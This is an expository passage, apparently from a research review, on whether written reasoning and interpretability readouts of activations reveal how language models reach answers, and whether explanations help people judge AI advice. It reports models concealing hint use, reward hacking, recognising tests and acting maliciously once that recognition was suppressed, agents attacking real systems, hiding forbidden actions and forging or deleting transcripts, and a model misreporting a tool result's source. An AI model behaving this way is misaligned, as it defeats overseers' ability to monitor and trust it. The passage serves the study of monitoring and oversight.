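Researchers can also try to find out when a model settles on its answer without changing the text it writes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using three methods to predict the model's final answer at many points in each chain of thought. They trained a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's activations, interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far revealed an answer.

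On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the interrupted model were often right from the beginning, long before Gemini could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all of the predictions started closer to chance and improved as the model wrote. The table shows the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. A difference of 0 means that each extra stretch of text helps both equally, as one would expect if the model works out its answer as it writes.

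| Model | Recall questions | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the distinction between justification and computation very well. GPT-OSS fits it less well because a fair amount of its text on the hard questions also lagged behind its activations.

Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

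But a model can still change its answer after the probe has predicted it with high confidence. In another case, a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. Someone who had stopped reading at the 37th step would have wrongly called the rest of the reasoning theatre. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that, but researchers can identify those responses only after the model has finished. Until then, the model may still be checking a tentative answer that is usually right.

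The checking rarely made much difference on the recall questions. When the researchers took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and cut the text by 68%. Most of the text therefore wasn't needed for the answer.

Reversals in the text are a more ambiguous sign. The researchers counted places where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation, and found 4.5 per 100 steps in ordinary responses and 2.0 in the consistently confident ones. They conclude that these reversals reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports that conclusion, but the confident responses still contained reversals, so a reader who sees a model write "wait" can't be sure that it was in doubt. The reversals also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

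### Hints that take work to use

DeepSeek-R1 did more genuine reasoning on harder questions, yet Chen and colleagues had found in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. In relative terms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 44% less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 32% less often. The results are compatible because a harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use. A model can copy an answer from a tag without any working, however difficult the question is. Chen and colleagues warned that monitoring written reasoning was unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least in settings like theirs, where the task didn't require such reasoning.

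Emmons and colleagues therefore made the hint itself harder to use. Their simple hint was a tag that named a wrong option. Their complex hint was a rule that the model had to work out, such as

(X + D) mod 4,

where A is 0, B is 1 and so on, and "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26. The remainder is 2, so the hint points to option C. The Gemini models they tested couldn't reliably work this out without writing. These models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. They followed the complex one little more often than chance would predict, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

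That experiment tested only Gemini models, and the researchers didn't release their data or code. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it could often answer without a hint, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the hinted option for lack of a better one. Restricting the questions this way roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints.

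They used two measures. Necessity shows how much a model needs to write in order to work out a hint:

necessity = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy without it.

If a model finds the option a hint points to 98% of the time when it can write out steps, and 43% of the time when it must answer immediately, the necessity of the written steps is 0.98 − 0.43, or 0.55. With four options, a model that couldn't do any of the work without writing would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so the highest score to expect is about 0.75.

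The unfaithfulness delta shows how often a model follows a hint without acknowledging it, beyond what chance explains:

unfaithfulness delta = concealed hint-following − no-hint baseline.

Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option on 3 of 60 questions without a hint, a baseline of 0.05. When hints point to that option, the model picks it on 30 questions, and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint on 21 of those. The rate of concealed following is 21/60, or 0.35, and subtracting the baseline gives a delta of 0.30. The nine cases in which the model acknowledged the hint don't count, because a monitor could have caught them.

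With simple hints, every model had a positive delta, from +0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to +0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, concealed following fell close to the baseline for most models, and GPT-5.5's delta dropped to +0.05. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at +0.17, although it received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always showed the calculation. GPT-OSS and Nemotron had little room to improve because they concealed little with simple hints.

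This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Gemini, but weaker evidence that models can't hide hard reasoning. Most models rarely followed the complex hints. They could nearly always work out such a hint when asked to do it in writing, so they may have been less inclined to use one that took effort. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate inability from reluctance. A stronger test would give models a reason to use the hint and a reason not to mention it, neither of which this experiment provided.

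The judge, another AI model, also applied different standards for disclosure to the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, it checked whether the reasoning referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. For a complex hint, it checked only whether the reasoning carried out the calculation. A model that calculated (X + D) mod 4 and then used chemistry to justify option C would pass. That standard suits monitoring for traces of the hint, but a model can meet it without honestly explaining its choice.

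### The same task can be hard for one model and easy for another

Dhoot and colleagues also tried five kinds of complex hint, each at three levels of difficulty. Most models had to write out their steps to multiply long numbers and take the remainder. The necessity of writing was between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but never above 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Most models could solve short logic puzzles immediately, but GPT-OSS-120B had to write them out.

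People can also misjudge how hard a task is for a model. The easiest multiplication hint was (381 × 350) mod 4, and one of the hardest was (42,098 × 4,657) mod 4. The remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number, so the second problem may be easier than it looks. A model that has learned this can replace 98 with 2 and 57 with 1, then multiply them to get 2, without computing the full product. This may be one reason most models' accuracy without writing hardly changed as the numbers grew.

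A developer who wants to argue that a model couldn't do something dangerous without writing about it has to measure that model on that task. A result for another model, or an impression of how hard the task is, isn't enough.

### Steps that models write without needing them

Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the calculation a hint required even when they could do it without writing. If models showed their reasoning only when they needed to, they would conceal most where they needed to write least, but the study found no such pattern. The share of concealed hint-following did not exceed 0.30 for any combination of model and hint type.

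Much of the visible reasoning was therefore a habit, as Korbak and colleagues had suggested it might be. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training after the initial stage reinforces this habit, though they have no definite explanation. They warn that the habit could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor. The shortcut penalties at OpenAI and Google had a similar effect.

Published versions of the open model OLMo-3 from several training stages give some indication of how training can change whether a model conceals its use of hints. After learning to imitate worked examples, OLMo-3 followed a simple hint 19% of the time and concealed doing so in 43% of those cases. It often derived the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and openly chose the hinted answer instead. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse responses, it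 followed the hint only 15% of the time but concealed doing so in 57% of those cases, and it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted option. After a final stage of training on problems with checkable answers, the figures were 10% and 51%.

A monitor might still have noticed the hint. In the final version, 76% of the responses that the judge counted as concealing it mentioned the planted information without treating it as the reason for the answer. These results cover only simple hints, because complex ones were too hard for some of the earlier versions, and other models may develop differently.

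### Models that need to write less

The replication didn't include the newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. The change also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. OpenAI has reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra.

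Such progress shrinks the set of tasks that a model has to do in writing. In the earlier example, a model worked out a hint 98% of the time with writing and 43% without, for a necessity of 0.55. If its successor manages 90% without writing, the necessity falls to 0.08. The successor may still write out the same steps, and a monitor may do just as well for a while. But the model would barely need those steps, so a change in training could remove them without making it much worse at the task.

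Dhoot and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because people will also give more capable models harder work. A research project that takes days can't fit into a forward pass, and they think dangerous capabilities are likely to be near the limit of what models can do. Their argument is plausible for difficult misbehaviour, such as planning a long attack on a computer network, but less reassuring when the work is hard and the misbehaviour is easy. A coding agent may need to write pages of reasoning to build a payment system but none to leave out one security check. Similarly, a patient's age could affect a diagnosis without appearing in the written reasoning.

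The argument that a model needs to write out its steps therefore has to be about the specific thing a monitor is looking for, and it may no longer hold when a new model comes out. A developer would have to test again what each model can do without writing, and would need to know that the model was trying its best, because a model that underperformed on purpose would seem to need the text more than it did. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into inspecting models' activations directly, partly because models do more reasoning without writing it down.

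## Whether a model's internal activity shows reasoning the text leaves out

When a language model works something out without writing down the steps, the only record of those steps is in its activations, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers can study activations by training simple classifiers called probes on them, breaking them into recognisable parts, tracing how those parts affect one another, or translating the activations into words.

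All of these methods can pick up information that the model never used, even if that information helps to predict the output. To show that the model relied on what a readout captures, researchers have to change the corresponding part of the activations and check whether the output changes as they expected.

### Probes

To build a probe, researchers collect activations from two groups of runs, such as runs in which a model cheated and runs in which it didn't. The probe learns a weight for each number in the list and adds up the results:

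score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Suppose the list had only three numbers, 0.8, 0.3 and 5, and the probe had learned the weights 2, −1 and 0. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 + 0, or 1.3. With a threshold of 1, the probe would report cheating. The third number, although the largest, would not affect the score because its weight is 0.

The interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). But such a signal can reflect something that merely occurs alongside cheating. If a model cheats mostly on hard problems, a probe might learn to recognise hard problems instead, and then raise false alarms about honest work.

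Changing the activations can help to rule this out. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first found no misalignment, because the model had recognised that they were tests. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how researchers compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model worked. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could resume looking for misbehaviour.

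### Features

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder can find things that nobody expected. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one. In the earlier examples, the activity for Texas and for pre-eclampsia consisted of groups of features. Lindsey and colleagues found these groups with a related method that used 30 million features.

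Researchers tested their labels for a model's internal features by turning those features up or down. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it had no record of him. They then turned up features associated with knowing the answer, and the model named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

The reverse experiment didn't work as expected, because turning up the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

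### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Tracing shows how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph for each prompt, with features as points and their influences as arrows, and removed whatever contributed little to the answer. For the sum 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57, then add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
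| Last digit | One number ends in 9, so add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate, so 59 appears as both "near 57" and "near 60". The two paths give the answer only when combined, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer again within that longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training data contains many explanations written by people, and it learned to produce similar ones.

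The best evidence for the last-digit path comes from the journal citations mentioned earlier, where the model has to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. In one citation, the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

It is harder to show that the model never carries a 1. The researchers fill the gaps between Claude and the replacement model with corrections they can't interpret. A carrying step could be hidden in those corrections, although nothing suggests that one is. An intervention can confirm that a path matters, but it can't show that the graph contains every path.

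### Translating activations into sentences

Labelling features and drawing graphs takes a lot of work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text that people can read, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy will usually do worse, so training rewards informative descriptions.

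The researchers measure success as

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the second copy's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The translators in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions captured much, but not all, of what was in the activations.

The researchers tested whether a description matched something the model used by editing the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended in "mouse"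 or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they replaced only "reward" with "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. Because the edit changed only whether even numbers were rewarded or penalised, it seems to have affected how the model represented the situation, and not just the word it was about to write.

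The descriptions also contain false statements. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, the description named a particular source that the text never mentioned. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. But the researchers could check only the claims about the text the model was reading. The descriptions might also invent motives, and there is no record of the model's reasoning to check them against.

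### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) designed the Jacobian lens, presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The lens gives a list of single words rather than sentences.

The method starts by measuring how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes at that point and afterwards. The effect depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

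J = average of (change in the final layer / change in the activation).

Suppose that strengthening one pattern in the activations raises the score for the word "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three different texts. The average is 2, so the pattern generally makes the model more likely to say "spider". Another pattern might change the score by +6, −5 and −1. Those changes average zero, so the lens would not detect the pattern despite its large effect in the first text.

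To read a new activation with the lens, researchers multiply it by J, convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring words. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, uses the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. An open model called Qwen answers correctly without writing any reasoning. It doesn't have to write "spider" to answer, but people can use the lens to look for that step in its activations.

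In safety tests of Claude models, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the models' text didn't make explicit. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that a model had recognised a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the parts of the activations associated with that recognition, the models sometimes behaved maliciously where they hadn't before. A developer who read only the original text might have concluded that the model was safe.

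The researchers also suppressed everything the lens can read. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complicated reasoning that it didn't write down. This is good evidence that the lens shows something models use to reason, though they also do a great deal without it.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention that disrupted a model's ability to report and reason about a text being in Spanish, while the model continued to handle the language automatically. An applicant's nationality might likewise affect a loan decision automatically and never appear in the lens. The original lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, which excludes many medical terms. Its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers.

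In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original counts every position in the 1,000 prompts equally, including those that contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate J for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also changes how the effects are calculated and filters out spurious words. It was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

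### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

A detector might learn to recognize when a model's written reasoning doesn't match its activations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to build such a detector, VERITAS, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*.

The researchers compared pairs of chains of thought that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. For each layer and stage, they calculated the average difference in activations between the two and used the lens to turn it into words. In the faithful reasoning, words about the question's context stayed prominent, and words about checking became more common later on. In the unfaithful reasoning, words about the context faded early, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them. The researchers then used a classifier to assess new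 chains of thought by how strongly they matched the words associated with faithful reasoning, and by how the match changed between layers and stages.

The table gives average results for the model Qwen3 on five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on faithful reasoning and its accuracy on unfaithful reasoning, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
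|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Activations across layers and stages | 0.749 |
| Answer tracing | How the model's leaning towards its answer develops | 0.655 |
| Probe | Activations at the last token of the reasoning | 0.637 |
| Early answering | The answer when researchers cut the reasoning short | 0.607 |
| AI judge | The written reasoning and answer | 0.575 |

With Llama 3.1, VERITAS scored 0.737 and the best other method scored 0.644. The AI judge did little better than guessing, so the activations seem to contain evidence about faithfulness that a reader of the text would miss.

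VERITAS's advantage over a simple probe varied a lot. On one dataset, VERITAS scored 0.852 and the probe 0.819. On difficult biology questions, none of the other methods scored above 0.552, while a version of VERITAS with fewer features scored 0.603.

A score of about 0.75 is also too low for a bank or a hospital to act on an alarm without checking it. If 100 of every 1,000 chains of thought are unfaithful and the detector labels 75% of each kind correctly, it will flag 75 unfaithful ones and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four alarms will be false. It will also miss 25 unfaithful ones. Because the detector learned from other people's labels, it has found patterns that go with the label "unfaithful", which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing a pattern changes the answer.

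### Two laboratories change their plans

Many researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer a whole model so they could say for certain whether it contained any deception. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They first measured how well the autoencoders' features rebuilt a model's activations, but Nanda says he learned little from this. Then they tried the features on practical tasks. For detecting or changing a concept they had already chosen, sparse autoencoders worked less well than probes and simple changes to activations like the one used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the features were good for finding explanations the team hadn't thought of when they didn't know why a model was doing something.

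In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for safety and judge their methods by results on tasks they can measure. Nanda still values curiosity-driven research, but after about two weeks of it his team tries to stop and find an objective test of whether they have learned anything true and useful.

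Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, after finding it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms in full. He cites the growing amount of reasoning that models don't write down and the need to find out why Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models.

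Translating activations into text has worked better than attempts at a full account, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

These changes weaken one argument against readable models, that researchers will soon be able to explain opaque ones completely. But both laboratories still expect to learn specific things from activations, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

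### A calculator that gave the wrong answer

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that it sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run some code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The instructions also stated that the user couldn't see the tool's output.

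The translated activations suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 while reading the question and drew on that answer when it replied. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Although the transcript looks like deliberate concealment, the researchers concluded that Opus noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They then checked this with a method that doesn't rely on the translator. A trace showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus processed the question, and that it outweighed a feature for 92 at the tool's output. This strongly supports the claim that Opus used its own earlier answer. The claim that it had no plan to deceive is less secure, because it rests on the absence of such a plan from the translator's output. Either way, Opus gave the user a correct answer and a misleading impression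 of where it came from.

In another investigation, researchers found direct evidence for their explanation in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some of the training data had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

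### Who can use a readout

In both investigations, the developer had the activations, the training data and people who knew how the translator tends to go wrong, so it could treat a readout as a lead to investigate. Readouts may be most useful to developers when a transcript fits more than one explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems mainly to operational failures, and said Claude had mistaken its targets for part of a simulation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company's later assessment contradicts this. Lindsey cites that assessment as an example of his team's recent work, and says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

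Outside auditors can use these methods too, if the developer lets them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Agents with access to translated activations were better at finding the cause, and could find it even without seeing the data that produced the misbehaviour.

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had no such access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the agents had researched how to fake or delete those transcripts, and that METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. He searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers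 couldn't either.

Henry thinks the tools' immaturity partly explains this, since Nanda's team had warned that most of them work poorly on long, complicated tasks done by AI agents. A record of the activations might still have helped the investigators spot a forged transcript. If developers want to be able to examine activations after the next incident, they will have to keep the model or save its activations while it runs.

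An ordinary user gains much less. If a doctor learns that features for pre-eclampsia were active, she knows a little more about how the model reached its suggestion, but she still has to decide whether her patient has pre-eclampsia. To trust the readout, she would have to trust the labels, the replacement model and the researchers' choice of what to leave out of the graph. She can't check any of these herself, whereas she could check a written rationale.

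She might get more from an alarm that warned her when the model was relying on something its written reasoning left out. She wouldn't need to understand activations to use it, just as she doesn't need to understand the electronics of a blood pressure monitor. But to trust it, she would need test results showing how often it missed problems and raised false alarms.

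## Whether explanations help people judge AI outputs

A hospital can test whether explanations help doctors judge an AI system's advice by using old cases with known outcomes. It gives doctors the advice, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without, and counts how often they reach the right answer. Explanations that help will lead doctors to accept more of the right advice or reject more of the wrong advice, not just make them feel more confident.

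Suppose a task has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, a reader accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. She gets 80 cases right, 72 by agreeing with the AI and 8 by overruling it.

| | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | All answers accepted | Cases the reader gets right |
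|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the reader's acceptance rate to 95% for both right and wrong answers. She gains 4 cases by rejecting fewer right answers but loses 7 by accepting more wrong ones, so she scores 3 points lower even though she trusts the AI more. With the explanation that exposes mistakes, she accepts less advice than she did at the start and scores 6 points higher.

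In general, an explanation raises the score if

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) > (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers),

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. For the persuasive explanation, the left side is 0.8 × 5, or 4 points, and the right side is 0.2 × 35, or 7.

The result therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases, the same persuasive explanation would raise the reader's score from 87.5 to 90.5, even though she would catch only one mistake in 20 instead of two in five. Her judgment would be worse, but she would score higher because she would reject fewer correct answers. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge, researchers need to know how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as the score.

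People's own ratings are an even poorer guide to whether explanations help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn that subjective measures and "proxy tasks" can mislead. In a typical proxy task, people use an explanation to predict the AI's answer, which they can do well without noticing that the answer is wrong.

### Separating the advice from the explanation

Many experiments compare people who receive advice and an explanation with people who receive no help. If the first group does better, the advice alone may be the reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies of people doing classification tasks and separates this comparison from a more informative one, in which both groups receive the advice but only one receives explanations.

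*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. Each effect in the table is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

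| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Haag: advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag: advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

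The second row isolates the effect of explanations, which is tiny. It covers 7,706 people, compared with 4,589 in the first row. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would add less than one point to the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

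Even this may overstate the benefit, because weak methods seem to have made explanations look more helpful than they are. In the studies that Haag considered least at risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. In the few he considered most at risk, for reasons such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting, it was 0.28.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for "counterfactuals", which show what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more. A counterfactual might help someone exploring how a loan decision works, but only slow down someone who has to sort a hundred comments quickly.

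Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. What mattered much more was who was better to begin with. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
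|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging who is right when they disagree with the AI, and an explanation they can't evaluate won't help much.

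In 2025 Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed a different body of research, 35 studies of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice too readily), and came to a similar conclusion. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

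There is some real variation around these averages, which mostly describe older kinds of explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published up to June 2023, and post-hoc methods like SHAP dominated the studies Haag found. A SHAP bar chart of the inputs that mattered is quite different from the fluent paragraph a language model writes to justify its answer.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

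*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such paragraphs in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners to decide which of 48 proposals for improving access to healthcare were good enough for the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind any failure.

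The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale gave plausible reasons for the recommendation but did not describe how GPT-4 had reached it.

Some of the criteria were objective, so screeners could settle them from facts, while others called for personal judgment. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, including a rationale did not significantly change how often screeners agreed. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners. One likely reason rationales had more effect on subjective criteria is that screeners can check a factual claim against the proposal but have nothing to look up when told that an idea isn't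 innovative enough.

Following the AI more often would improve decisions if the AI were right. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that both groups with AI did better than people alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations didn't improve decisions further. Screeners were more inclined to agree with the AI when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria.

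*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations alone improved screeners' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to go along with a rejection, even of proposals that a panel of experts wanted to advance. They also overruled fewer mistaken recommendations. The researchers attribute these results to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

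Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% for people who never saw its recommendations. The rationales seem mainly to have changed which recommendations people followed. They made screeners more cautious, so fewer proposals got through, both weak and promising. The researchers think this caution could be useful in detecting fraud, where wrongly investigating an honest claim may cost less than paying a dishonest one.

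"Mistaken" here means that GPT-4 disagreed with a panel of four experts. The experts could have been wrong about some of the rejected proposals, since nobody knows which would have succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that a rationale can change people's decisions without bringing them closer to the experts', but it is weaker evidence about how many good ideas were rejected.

Some screeners may have used the rationales well, judging by the mouse movements that Lane and colleagues recorded. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overruled it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to read. Reading closely may have helped them find mistakes, but screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 would also have had a reason to click more, to look for support for their view.

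Similar results for accuracy have appeared outside innovation contests. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were, found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who saw only the predictions, no matter how persuasive the explanations were. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse, but the researchers say this needs more evidence.

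### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Readers may reasonably decide not to check an AI's reasons, though the earlier case for checkable reasons assumed that they would. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage themselves or by working through the summary and explanation. Both methods took about the same effort, and people mostly accepted what the AI told them.

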